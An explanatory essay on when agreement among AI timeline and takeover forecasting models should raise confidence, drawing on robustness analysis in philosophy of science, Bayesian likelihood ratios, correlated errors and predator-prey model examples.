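# When Agreement Across AI Forecasting Models Should Raise Confidence

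## Models, assumptions and the appeal of agreement

People build AI forecasting models to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, or how likely it is that AI systems will take control from humans. Forecasters have published many since 2020, and the results are sometimes close, as they were for three forecasting methods in August 2026. Suppose that three models put the arrival of an AI that can do a software engineer's job in 2029, 2030 and 2030. A reader who has seen only the first model has some reason to expect the milestone around 2029. Does seeing all three give the reader more reason, and if so, how much more?

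Philosophers of science have argued over a general version of this question since the 1960s. They use the term robustness analysis for checking whether several different models give the same result. Biologists, economists and climate scientists all do this, but philosophers still disagree about whether it gives a reason to believe the result.

Forecasts of advanced AI come in two main families. A timeline model is a quantitative model that gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for an AI milestone. Typically, the forecaster picks a quantity that has been growing, estimates the level it must reach for the milestone to arrive, and projects when it will reach that level. One such quantity is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success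 rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Some timeline models also include feedback, because an AI that writes software may speed up the research that produces the next AI.

A takeover model estimates the probability that AI systems will take control from humans, or describes how they could. Some are arguments in steps, where the author gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Others are formal models of conflict or competition, or scenarios, which are written accounts of how events might unfold. Agreement is harder to define for takeover models because two authors can give the same probability but describe quite different mechanisms, or the reverse.

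### What a model contains

Few terms in the philosophy of science are as contested as "model", as Veit (2019) notes in *Model Pluralism*, so this section uses a working definition. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) takes a model to be a concrete or mathematical entity that people can use to represent a target system, the part of the world they want to learn about. For a timeline model, the target system is roughly the AI industry, with its chips, researchers, budgets and software. The model contains some assumptions that its builder intends to be accurate and some idealizations, which are known departures from the truth.

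A result can therefore be true of a model without being true of the world. Anyone with the spreadsheet can check that "given these growth rates and this threshold, the milestone falls in 2030", but "the milestone will arrive in 2030" is a claim about the world. Harris, whose running example is a model of predators and prey, distinguishes "model land" from the actual world and insists that the step from one to the other needs its own justification. When three models agree, we have three facts about model land, and applying them to the world still requires that justification.

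Whether those facts are informative about the world depends on which assumptions produced them. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) sorts a model's assumptions into three kinds by their function.

- **Substantial assumptions** pick out the causal factors that make up the mechanism the modeller wants to make claims about. The modeller hopes that this mechanism really operates in the target system, and that its effect there is not minor. An AI example: more training computation makes AI systems more capable.
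- **Galilean assumptions** remove other influences so that the mechanism can work undisturbed. Each one states that some factor with a known or presumed effect is absent. An AI example: no war, regulation or chip shortage interrupts the growth of computation.
- **Tractability assumptions** are false or arbitrary assumptions that the modeller makes only so that the model can be solved. An AI example: the forecaster's uncertainty about next decade's growth rate has exactly the shape of a bell curve.

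A modeller can usually say how to relax a Galilean assumption, for example by putting the chip shortage back in. Tractability assumptions are harder to relax because the modeller often has no more realistic alternative and can only swap one falsehood for another, which is why Kuorikoski and colleagues worry about them most. If a result disappears when a Galilean assumption changes, the modeller has learned of a factor that may matter in the world, but if the change was to a tractability assumption, the result was probably an artefact of the mathematics.

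These kinds of assumption are harder to separate in practice. Kuorikoski and colleagues grant that one stated assumption can serve two purposes at once, and that modellers often cannot tell in advance which kind an assumption is. The shape of a growth curve is an example. Suppose that an AI's time horizon must double ten times before some milestone, and that the first doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, the milestone is five years away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it is about 39 months away. A forecaster may have picked the first curve because it is easy to fit, but the choice also implies that progress does not accelerate. Harris similarly argues that even when no simple formula is strictly true of the target system, one can be closer to the truth than another, so it is odd to treat the choice as only a matter of convenience.

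### Independent lies and independent routes

The idea of using several models to get around false assumptions comes from population biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, starts by explaining why a complete model is unworkable. It would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists have to simplify, and then they cannot be sure whether a result reflects the essentials of the model or the details of the simplification. Map readers don't have this problem, because they know that distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground and that the colours are arbitrary.

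Levins's remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, the biologist has a "robust theorem", which depends relatively little on the details of any one model. Levins summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a phrase that later writers keep quoting.

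Levins's own example is the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to live under a wide range of conditions. One model allowed only a few distinct types of environment, and a second allowed a continuous range. Both ignored genetics, so a third included a gene with two variants. The results broadly agreed, and Levins counted the proposition as a robust theorem.

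His example of a theorem that fails is more instructive for anyone looking at agreeing forecasts. The proposition is that a high intrinsic rate of growth leads to a smaller average population. It follows from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had derived the same result from a many-species system with no K in it at all. So two rather different models agreed, and Levins rejected the result anyway. He traced the agreement to a side effect that nobody had intended when defining r: a high r speeds up growth when the population is small, and also speeds up the crash when it is too large. Real populations may or may not behave like that. Adding a term −px for deaths from outside predators is enough to reverse the result even in the simple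 equation, since the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

Levins did not offer the method as a guarantee. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, a commentary on his work, compares it to the old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should look for the truth where independent lies intersect.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, turned the proposal into a general account of how fallible people find out what is real. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes a procedure that covers experiments and measurements as well as models. The investigator tries several independent ways of reaching a result, looks for what stays the same across them, determines how far that agreement extends and what it depends on, and explains where it fails.

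The argument for trusting agreement uses arithmetic from reliability engineering. Suppose each step in a chain of reasoning goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A derivation with m steps then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. With ten steps and a 5% chance of error at each, that is about 60%, so the derivation fails about 40% of the time. If three such derivations fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. In Wimsatt's terms, a result with several independent derivations is surer than even the strongest of them.

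This calculation depends on the three derivations being independent. If they go through the same ten steps in different notation, they fail together 40% of the time, and the second and third add nothing. Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for cases where an investigator presumes on weak evidence that the routes are independent when they are not. He also noted a problem specific to models. Levins thought of robustness analysis as sampling from a space of possible models, but nobody can be sure that the sample is representative.

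### Why agreement between instruments persuades

Kuorikoski and colleagues restate Wimsatt's idea as the claim that it would be a remarkable coincidence if independent methods gave the same answer and that answer corresponded to nothing real. Harris tests this idea with bathroom scales. A person steps on several scales from different manufacturers and suppliers, and every one shows 300 pounds, far more than the person expected. Any one scale could be faulty, but the person has no reason to think they all have the same fault. If the reading is wrong, several unrelated faults happen to have produced the same number. If the person really weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is not a coincidence, because the same weight causes every reading.

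The inference depends on the scales coming from different manufacturers. If one factory had made them all and miscalibrated the springs, their agreement would show only that the number was not due to chance.

Astronomers face the same issue in measuring the Hubble constant, the present rate at which the universe expands. *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant* (Gueguen, 2022) reviews results from several methods that use relatively nearby objects. A method based on pulsating stars called Cepheids gives about 74 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and methods based on gravitational lensing, Mira stars and natural microwave lasers give between 73 and 74. Cosmologists infer a value of 67.4 from the early universe. Many cosmologists took the agreement among the nearby methods as a sign that no hidden error could explain the gap. Gueguen thinks they drew this conclusion too soon, and that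 agreement among uncertain measurements deserves this weight only after a successful search for unidentified errors.

Models raise a further problem because a scale reads 300 pounds due to the person standing on it, but nothing that happens in 2030 can affect a spreadsheet written in 2026. Harris argues that the coincidence therefore remains even when the conclusion is true, since its truth does not by itself explain why several models with different false assumptions reached it. Someone has to give a reason to think that these particular models would agree on the answer if it were correct. For a timeline model, that reason would have to involve common causes, with the growth in chips and research that will eventually produce the milestone also having produced the data in the forecast. This may well be true in a given case, but it has to be argued for that case, which is unnecessary for a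 bathroom scale.

### Which kind of robustness a forecast has

Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that people praise robustness as if it were one thing, and so apply reasons that support one kind to another. Three of the kinds he distinguishes are relevant to forecasting.

Robustness of measurement means that different instruments or procedures agree on one quantity, as with the scales. Robustness of inference means that an analyst draws the same conclusion from a fixed body of data under several statistical specifications. Robustness of derivation means that models with different assumptions lead to the same result.

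Agreement between AI forecasts is mostly robustness of derivation, as when one forecaster reasons from computation, another from time horizons, and both arrive at 2030. Some of it is robustness of inference, as when several people fit different curves to the same record of past AI performance. None of it is robustness of measurement, because nobody can measure an event that has not happened. Forecasters do measure their inputs, but two models that start from the same measurement share its errors.

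The distinction matters because each kind of agreement needs a different check. Thoma (2012), in *On the Robustness of Economic Models*, points out that agreement between varied sources of evidence gives some support if the sources are independent, whereas agreement between analyses of one data set gives some support if the analyst has tried all the reasonable options. Three curves that all point to 2030 are weak support if a dozen equally reasonable curves remain untried. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, also distinguishes a new experiment that agrees with an old one, which adds an observation of the world, from a new derivation, which does not. On its own, a new derivation can give only what Lehtinen calls non-empirical confirmation, a firmer belief that the result comes from the assumptions the models share. Testing whether those assumptions are true requires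 evidence from elsewhere.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Three terms from probability theory make the opening question precise. The prior is how probable someone takes a hypothesis to be before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is how probable they take it to be afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the posterior should equal the prior.

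The three fit together most simply in odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader gives a prior of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, to the hypothesis that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030. A timeline model then outputs a date in 2029. The reader thinks such a model would give a date that early 60% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 6 to 7 and the posterior is about 46%.

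The 60% and the 30% are hard to establish. A manufacturer can find out how often a scale errs by testing it against known weights, but nobody can test a model this way if the event it forecasts has never occurred. The reader has to judge the model's reliability from its assumptions and from whatever it has predicted so far.

The second and third models also give 2030. If each adds as much new information as the first, each doubles the odds again, to 12 to 7 and then 24 to 7, which brings the reader to about 77%. If they are relabelled copies of the first, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the reader has seen the first, and the reader should stay at 46%.

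## How shared assumptions limit what agreement can show

In the last example, the reader reaches 77% if the three models are independent and stays at 46% if they are copies. The builders of real forecasting models make some choices separately and others in common, so agreement between their models usually supports a figure between those two. In some cases, though, agreement is weaker evidence than a single model's answer.

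### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose three models each predict whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, and each is right 80% of the time. A model then predicts yes with probability 0.8 if the milestone will arrive by then and 0.2 if it won't, so one yes has a likelihood ratio of 4.

Suppose the models are conditionally independent, so that once you know whether the hypothesis is true, knowing one model's answer doesn't help you predict another's. The probability of three yeses is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.512 / 0.008 = 64, the product of the three individual ratios of 4, and it moves a reader who starts at 50% to 98.5%.

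Conditionally independent answers can still be related. Before seeing any answers, a reader with a 50% prior gives the second model a 50% chance of answering yes. After the first model answers yes, that chance rises to 68%, because the hypothesis now seems more likely and the models tend to answer yes when it is true. Conditional independence rules out only connections beyond this one. Once the hypothesis is known to be true, one model's answer must not change the probability of the other's, and the same must hold if it is known to be false.

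The likelihood ratio is one of several measures philosophers have proposed for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001) showed that the basic lesson does not depend on choosing that measure. Two results are independent regarding a hypothesis, in the sense used here, if each supports it just as strongly whether or not you know the other. On several popular measures, two independent results that each support a hypothesis support it more strongly together than either does alone. Fitelson suggests that conditional independence is enough to make two results independent in this sense. Harris doubts that the theorem is much use for models, because models with the same substantial assumptions rarely if ever meet the condition.

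### One assumption in common

The models might instead share an assumption, for example that spending on computation will keep growing at its recent rate. The reader assigns a probability of 0.8 to this assumption being sound. If it is sound, each model is still right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If it is unsound, every model predicts that the milestone will arrive, whether or not it will.

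For n models that all give a yes, the likelihood ratio is now

(0.8 × 0.8^n + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2^n + 0.2).

The top line is the probability of n yeses if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom line is the probability if it is false. The 0.2 at the end of both lines is the chance that the assumption is unsound, in which case the models agree whether or not the hypothesis is true.

| Agreeing models | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared assumption | Posterior from a 50% prior, with the shared assumption | Probability that the assumption is unsound |
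|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 70% | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 3.1 | 75% | 42% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.0 | 75% | 49% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.3 | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 1.4 | 59% | 82% |

Once we account for a shared assumption, three agreeing models provide less evidence than one model did without it. The evidence is strongest when two models agree and weakens as more are added, so five agreeing models provide no more evidence than one.

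To see why, suppose that two models have returned a yes and a third is about to report. If the hypothesis is false, there is an 86% chance that the models share an unsound assumption, since two models with a sound one would rarely both be wrong. The probability of a third yes is then 89%. If the hypothesis is true, the assumption is probably sound (72%), but a model with a sound assumption still misses a true hypothesis one time in five, so the probability of a third yes is only 86%. A third yes is therefore slightly more probable if the hypothesis is false, and on its own it has a likelihood ratio of 0.96.

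The ratio falls because models with a sound assumption sometimes miss a true hypothesis. If they never did, the ratio would keep rising with each model, through 2.8, 4.3 and 4.8, but it would never pass 5. In general, if a shared fault has probability f and makes every model output yes, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/f, no matter how many models there are or how good they are. With f at 0.2, a reader who starts at 50% can reach at most 83%. A much smaller chance of a shared fault also matters. If the reader were 99% sure of the shared assumption, three yeses from the original models would have a ratio of 29 instead of 64.

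The example overstates how strongly the models' agreement supports the hypothesis, because it treats the soundness of the assumption as unrelated to the hypothesis. If spending on computation stalls, the milestone is less likely to arrive by 2030. If the assumption is sound with probability 0.9 when the hypothesis is true and 0.7 when it is false, three yeses have a ratio of 1.8. With seven or more models, the ratio for unanimous yeses is below 1, so their agreement is evidence against the hypothesis.

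The effect of a shared assumption also depends on the direction of the error it would cause. If an unsound assumption would have made every model output no, a unanimous yes would prove that the assumption was sound, and the ratio for three models would return to 64. So a forecaster who knows that a shared simplification tends to make predicted dates later can worry less about it when the models agree on an early date.

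### Unanimity as a warning

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern with much rarer faults. In one of their examples, a Roman pot dug up in Britain may be of British or Italian origin. A laboratory test for a trace element typical of British clay gives the wrong result 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during production, and these test positive 90% of the time whether they are British or Italian. If the two origins are equally likely at the start, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests in a row, then falls with further positive tests to about 62% after twenty. It falls because, with a 30% error rate, even an ordinary British pot would almost never test positive twenty times in a row.

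Their second case is a police line-up. They draw on an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups have a bias that leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from a 50% prior to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has the bias, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

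The ceiling of 1/f has a counterpart in cryptography. Programs use a repeated test to check whether a large number is prime. Each run wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, and the program repeats the test until the chance of error is supposedly 1 in 2^128. But a stray memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2^80 times the intended error rate. Repeating the test more times does not reduce that chance.

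Gunn and colleagues note that the decline reverses if the faulty process still carries some information. The probability first falls as the fault becomes apparent, then rises again once there is enough data to learn from the weaker test. But someone with three or four timeline models has far too few to reach that recovery.

Gunn and colleagues also connect the effect to a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all of its judges found guilty. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule: a sentence must wait until the next day in the hope of new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues also concede that judges who talk to one another do not reach independent verdicts. Still, the arithmetic supports the rule, and it also applies to the models' shared assumption about spending. If four models give a yes and the fifth gives a no, the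 assumption must be sound, since an unsound one would have led all five to a yes. The likelihood ratio is then 64, compared with 2.3 for five yeses. The gap is this large only because an unsound assumption is taken to produce a yes every time. If it instead leads each model to a yes with probability 0.9, the ratio is 5.6 for the split result and 3.2 for the unanimous one.

### Whether varied evidence is always stronger

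If shared faults are the problem, it seems a reader should prefer models with less in common. This follows what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) shows that the thesis has exceptions.

The details are in Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, and in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. They imagine an instrument that is reliable with probability r, in which case its readings are always correct. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive reading with probability a whatever the truth is. (A model that is right 80% of the time fits this description, with a 60% chance of being reliable and a 40% chance of being a fair coin.)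 They then compare two positive readings from one instrument with one positive reading from each of two independent instruments. Using two instruments gives more support only if

(1 − a)(1 − r) < 0.5.

Suppose a and r are both 0.1 and the instruments test the hypothesis directly. Two positive readings from a single instrument then have a likelihood ratio of about 12, while one from each of two instruments has a ratio of only about 4.5. A randomizer that rarely gives a positive reading would very rarely give two in a row, so the repetition suggests the instrument is reliable.

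This result depends on unreliable instruments giving random readings, as Bovens and Hartmann say. In a passage Harris quotes, they exclude unreliable instruments that accurately measure the wrong thing, because those would also agree with each other. A flawed timeline model is much more like one of these instruments than like a randomizer. Running the same spreadsheet twice gives the same date twice, which is not evidence that the spreadsheet is reliable.

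Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, made a similar criticism, using the example of an economist who computes the same correlation twice. Claveau replaced the randomizer with a source that, if unreliable, has a fixed bias towards yes or towards no. A second positive report from the same source then adds nothing, and a report from an independent source is always better. The thesis therefore holds, but only when comparing full independence with none. When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, exceptions reappeared, and a second yes could even lower the probability of the hypothesis. All the exceptions involved sources with less than an 18% chance of being reliable, so Claveau suggested reading the result as a warning against very weak sources.

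Claveau and Grenier overturned that reading in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* by finding exceptions with sources that are probably reliable. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a 50% probability and has several consequences that a source can check. Each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a one in three chance of being biased towards yes.

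A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. If the source checks the same consequence again, the probability stays at 79%, because the second report is certain to match the first. A positive report on a different consequence lowers it to 67%. Even if the hypothesis is true, the two consequences are unlikely to both hold, so a bias towards yes becomes the better explanation. The probability of that bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. An AI forecaster could face the same problem when a single evaluation method keeps finding surprising signs of rapid progress.

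Such exceptions can also occur when the reports come from independent sources. In another example from Claveau and Grenier, two independent sources bring the hypothesis's probability to 85% if they check the same consequence and to 79% if they check different ones. But the exceptions disappear when a consequence is at least as good at revealing a true hypothesis as at ruling out a false one. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Variety of Evidence* (2020) is more favourable to the thesis. It defines variety using entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Under this definition, the thesis holds in many models, though not in general.

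Looking for models with less in common is therefore still a sensible default. An extra model's yes should raise confidence if and only if, given the answers already collected, that answer is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

### The effective number of models

When models give distributions over dates instead of yes-or-no answers, agreement affects how wide the combined forecast should be. Suppose three forecasts all centre on 2030 and each has a standard deviation of 2 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true date falls between 2028 and 2032.

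One way to combine the forecasts is to average the distributions, giving each year the mean of its three probabilities. Statisticians call this a mixture, and the AI Futures Model, a timeline model, uses a weighted one. A mixture of three identical distributions is the same distribution, so the standard deviation stays at 2 years. Averaging suits a reader who thinks one of the models is right but doesn't know which, but not a reader who thinks three forecasts together contain more information than one, because a mixture of equally wide distributions is never narrower than its components.

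The alternative is to treat each forecast as a separate measurement of the date, with its own error. Averaging n independent errors divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, which gives 2/√3, or 1.15 years. If the errors are correlated, averaging helps less. When every forecast has standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

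σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of models, which is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the correlated group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of forecasts is n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. With ρ = 0.7, three forecasts count as 3/2.4 = 1.25 independent ones, and the combined standard deviation is 2/√1.25, or 1.79 years. The reduction is small because 2.8 of each forecast's variance of 4 comes from an error that all three forecasts share, and only 1.2 comes from an error of its own. Averaging cuts the 1.2 to 0.4 but leaves the 2.8 unchanged.

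Adding models barely changes this. With ρ = 0.7, ten forecasts count as 1.37 independent forecasts. An unlimited number would count as 1/ρ, or 1.43, and the combined forecast would have a standard deviation of 1.67 years. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out limits of this kind and called them "remarkably low". When there are many models, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the number of independent forecasts they are worth. With ρ = 0.2, ten forecasts count as 3.6. An earlier paper, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources.

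The formula does not use the distance between the forecasts. If σ and ρ are known, forecasts of 2025, 2030 and 2035 give a combined forecast exactly as wide as three forecasts of 2030 would. This distance matters only as evidence about σ and ρ. Three independent forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 years would span about 3.4 years on average from earliest to latest. With the same standard deviation and ρ = 0.7, they would span about 1.9 years.

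Forecasts of 2029, 2030 and 2030 span only one year. This could be luck, or the forecasters could be more accurate than they think, or they could share a large error. The dates can't show whether there is a shared error, because it would move all three forecasts without changing the gaps between them. The reader has to estimate the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) by comparing the models' assumptions or by examining their past errors, as climate scientists have done.

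### When to sharpen a pooled forecast

Averaging forecasts can also leave a reader with too little confidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it has two heads. Each sees one flip, which comes up heads, and each correctly says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should be 4/5. The average is 2/3 in both cases, and a reader cannot tell from the two forecasts alone which case it is.

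Moving an average away from the middle, for example from 2/3 to 4/5, is known as extremizing or sharpening. To work out how much of it is right, Satopää and colleagues suppose that an event depends on a large pool of small pieces of information, and that each forecaster sees some of the pool. If all the forecasters see the same pieces, the average needs no sharpening. The less their information overlaps, the more sharpening it needs. For N equally informed forecasters, any two of whom have a fraction λ of their information in common, the typical amount of sharpening contains the factor

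N / (1 + (N − 1)λ),

which is the effective-number formula with overlap in place of correlation. The right amount varies from case to case, and sometimes sharpening makes a forecast worse. In their model, though, a small amount is more likely to help than to hurt.

A forecast of a date cannot be sharpened by moving it towards the nearest extreme, because dates have no extremes. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, instead define sharpening as moving a forecast away from the baseline, which is the forecast someone would make with no specific information. They prove that a weighted average of different forecasts is too close to the baseline even when each forecast is well calibrated. Their definition also corrects the common mistake of moving a probability towards whichever of zero or one is closer. Where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast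 of 30% for tomorrow should go up, even though 30% is closer to zero.

Suppose three forecasters predicting a date all start from a bell curve centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each then studies a separate piece of evidence that points to 2030, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Each should move to 2032, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. The average of their dates is 2032, but someone with all three pieces of evidence would arrive at 2030.8, more than a year earlier than any of the individual forecasts, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 years. If the forecasters had all studied the same piece of evidence, 2032 with a standard deviation of about 4.5 years would be the right combined forecast.

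Sharpening is therefore justified when the individual forecasts are well calibrated and the forecasters draw on different information. Close agreement between good forecasters is not enough to justify it. The 2014 version of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* discusses teams of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, whose average forecast often needs little or no sharpening. Its explanation is that their forecasts have already converged and are probably close to what someone with all of the team's information would say. Satopää and colleagues likewise expect the need for sharpening to fall when forecasters collaborate or share resources.

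Both conditions are hard to check for AI timelines, which also lack an agreed baseline comparable to the frequency of rain. The choice of baseline can determine whether sharpening moves the average forecast earlier or later. An average of 2032 moves earlier if the baseline is 2040, but later if it is 2028.

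## The argument that agreement among simplified models confirms their common core

Levins wanted his models to share an assumption, even though a shared assumption weakens agreement as evidence for what the models predict. Philosophers who defend his method think agreement then supports the claim that the models' common core, the substantial assumptions they all contain, produces the result in nature as well as in the models. Philosophers and biologists have disputed this since the early 1990s, often using the same example, a model of predators and prey.

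### A poison that leaves more prey

In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently analysed the simplest model of predation. With V prey and P predators, it consists of two equations:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP.

Prey multiply at rate r when there are no predators, and predators die at rate m. The number a measures how readily a predator catches prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey caught.

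Both populations rise and fall in a cycle that never settles. Dividing the first equation by V gives the prey population's growth rate, r − aP. The prey population returns to its starting size after each full cycle, so this rate must average zero over the cycle, and the average number of predators is therefore r/a. The same step with the second equation gives an average of m/(ab) prey. Neither population would change if both were at these levels.

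The average number of prey depends on how fast predators die, and the average number of predators depends on how fast prey multiply. Suppose r is 1 per year, m is 0.5, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1. The averages are then 500 prey and 100 predators. If someone sprays a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 per year, r falls to 0.8 and m rises to 0.7. The averages become 700 prey and 80 predators. The average number of prey rises even though the poison kills them, because predators that die faster need more food to replace those that die.

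Philosophers call this result the Volterra principle. The original puzzle, which Lehtinen mentions, was a rise in predatory fish in the Adriatic during the First World War. Fishing kills predators and prey alike, so a wartime drop in fishing should favour the predators.

The equations are plainly false of any real sea. Prey can multiply without limit and predators never get full. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, checks whether the result depends on these falsehoods. First, prey growth slows as their number approaches a limit K, so r becomes r(1 − V/K). Then predators get full as well: each can catch at most c prey a year, and the catch per predator changes from aV to c(1 − e^(−aV/c)). With K at 2,000, c at 10 and the same poison, the populations balance at these levels:

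| Model | Prey | Prey with poison | Predators | Predators with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 700 | 100 | 80 |
| Limit on prey growth | 500 | 700 | 75 | 45 |
| Limit on prey growth, and predators get full | 693 | 1,204 | 91 | 34 |

The principle holds in all three, but other features of the original model are more fragile. As soon as prey growth has a limit, the endless cycle disappears and the size of the swings no longer depends only on the starting numbers.

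Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, extended the checks and distinguished three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the numbers change, structural robustness if it holds when the form of the equations changes, and representational robustness if it holds in a different kind of model. To test representational robustness, they used two computer models that follow individual animals instead of population totals, and the principle also held in both.

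It does not hold in every model of predators and prey. None of the three models in the table includes crowding among predators. Suppose crowding adds a term −qP² to the second equation of the original model, with q at 0.02. The poison then reduces predators from 100 to 80, as in the original, but it also reduces prey from 2,500 to 2,300. Fewer predators means less crowding, so each predator needs less food, and this outweighs the extra deaths from the poison. (If q is below 0.01, prey still increase.) A reader who had seen only the three agreeing models would have had no reason to expect the fall in prey.

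### A theorem with an "if" in it

Weisberg describes robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps, some of which can overlap.

1. Examine a varied group of models to see whether they all give the same result.
2. Find the structure that the models have in common and that generates the result.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a description of something in the world.
4. Vary the situation in as many ways as possible to learn what breaks the link between the structure and the result.

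The product is a robust theorem, a conditional statement of the form "other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result will follow". For predators and prey, the condition is that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The crowded predators do not meet this condition, because their death rate accounts for only a fifth of those 2,500 prey, so they do not refute the theorem. Harris states the principle with a looser condition, that more predators means fewer prey and more prey means more predators. The crowded predators meet that condition, so the principle avoids refutation only because it includes the words "other things being equal".

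In Weisberg's view, the four steps are a way to discover the theorem but do not confirm it. Confirmation comes from scientists' long experience that a certain kind of mathematics can represent a certain kind of thing, which he calls low-level confirmation. Suppose a biologist has watched a population for 20 generations and found that it follows the logistic equation. Predicting that the population will keep following it is somewhat risky. It is much safer to say that *if* it does, the equation will predict its size. Robust theorems are also conditional, which makes them safe but means they cannot predict anything by themselves. Someone who wants to use the Volterra principle on a real lake must also show that the lake has the right structure and that nothing else interferes.

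The best way to show that a phenomenon has the structure its models share is to observe it. Where data are scarce, Weisberg offers a substitute: if a sufficiently varied set of models all have the structure, the phenomenon very probably has it too. This is hard to accept, because modellers put the structure in the models and may all have done so for the same bad reason. Kuorikoski and colleagues cite an example from Wimsatt. Many different models of evolution had the result that selection between groups has no effect, and Wimsatt traced the agreement to a reductionist bias they all shared.

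### Trading one falsehood for another

Kuorikoski and colleagues adopt most of this procedure but draw a stronger conclusion from it. They argue that if a result still holds when the modeller swaps one tractability assumption for another, the modeller may rationally become more confident that the models' common core produces it.

The main example comes from economics. In 1991 Paul Krugman modelled two identical regions in which farm workers stay put and factory workers can move. Firms want to be near their customers, workers want to be near a variety of goods, and shipping costs money. Factories cluster in one region when large factories have much lower costs per unit, firms have a lot of market power and shipping is cheap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman made the unrealistic assumption that a fraction of each shipment melts in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists made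 shipping costs proportional and gave consumers different preferences. These assumptions were no more realistic, but they were false in different ways, and factories still clustered under the same conditions.

The result did change when economists also added a cost for shipping farm goods, and a high enough cost kept industry spread out. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because free shipping for farm goods was a Galilean assumption, one that deliberately leaves out a real influence, and relaxing it revealed another cause.

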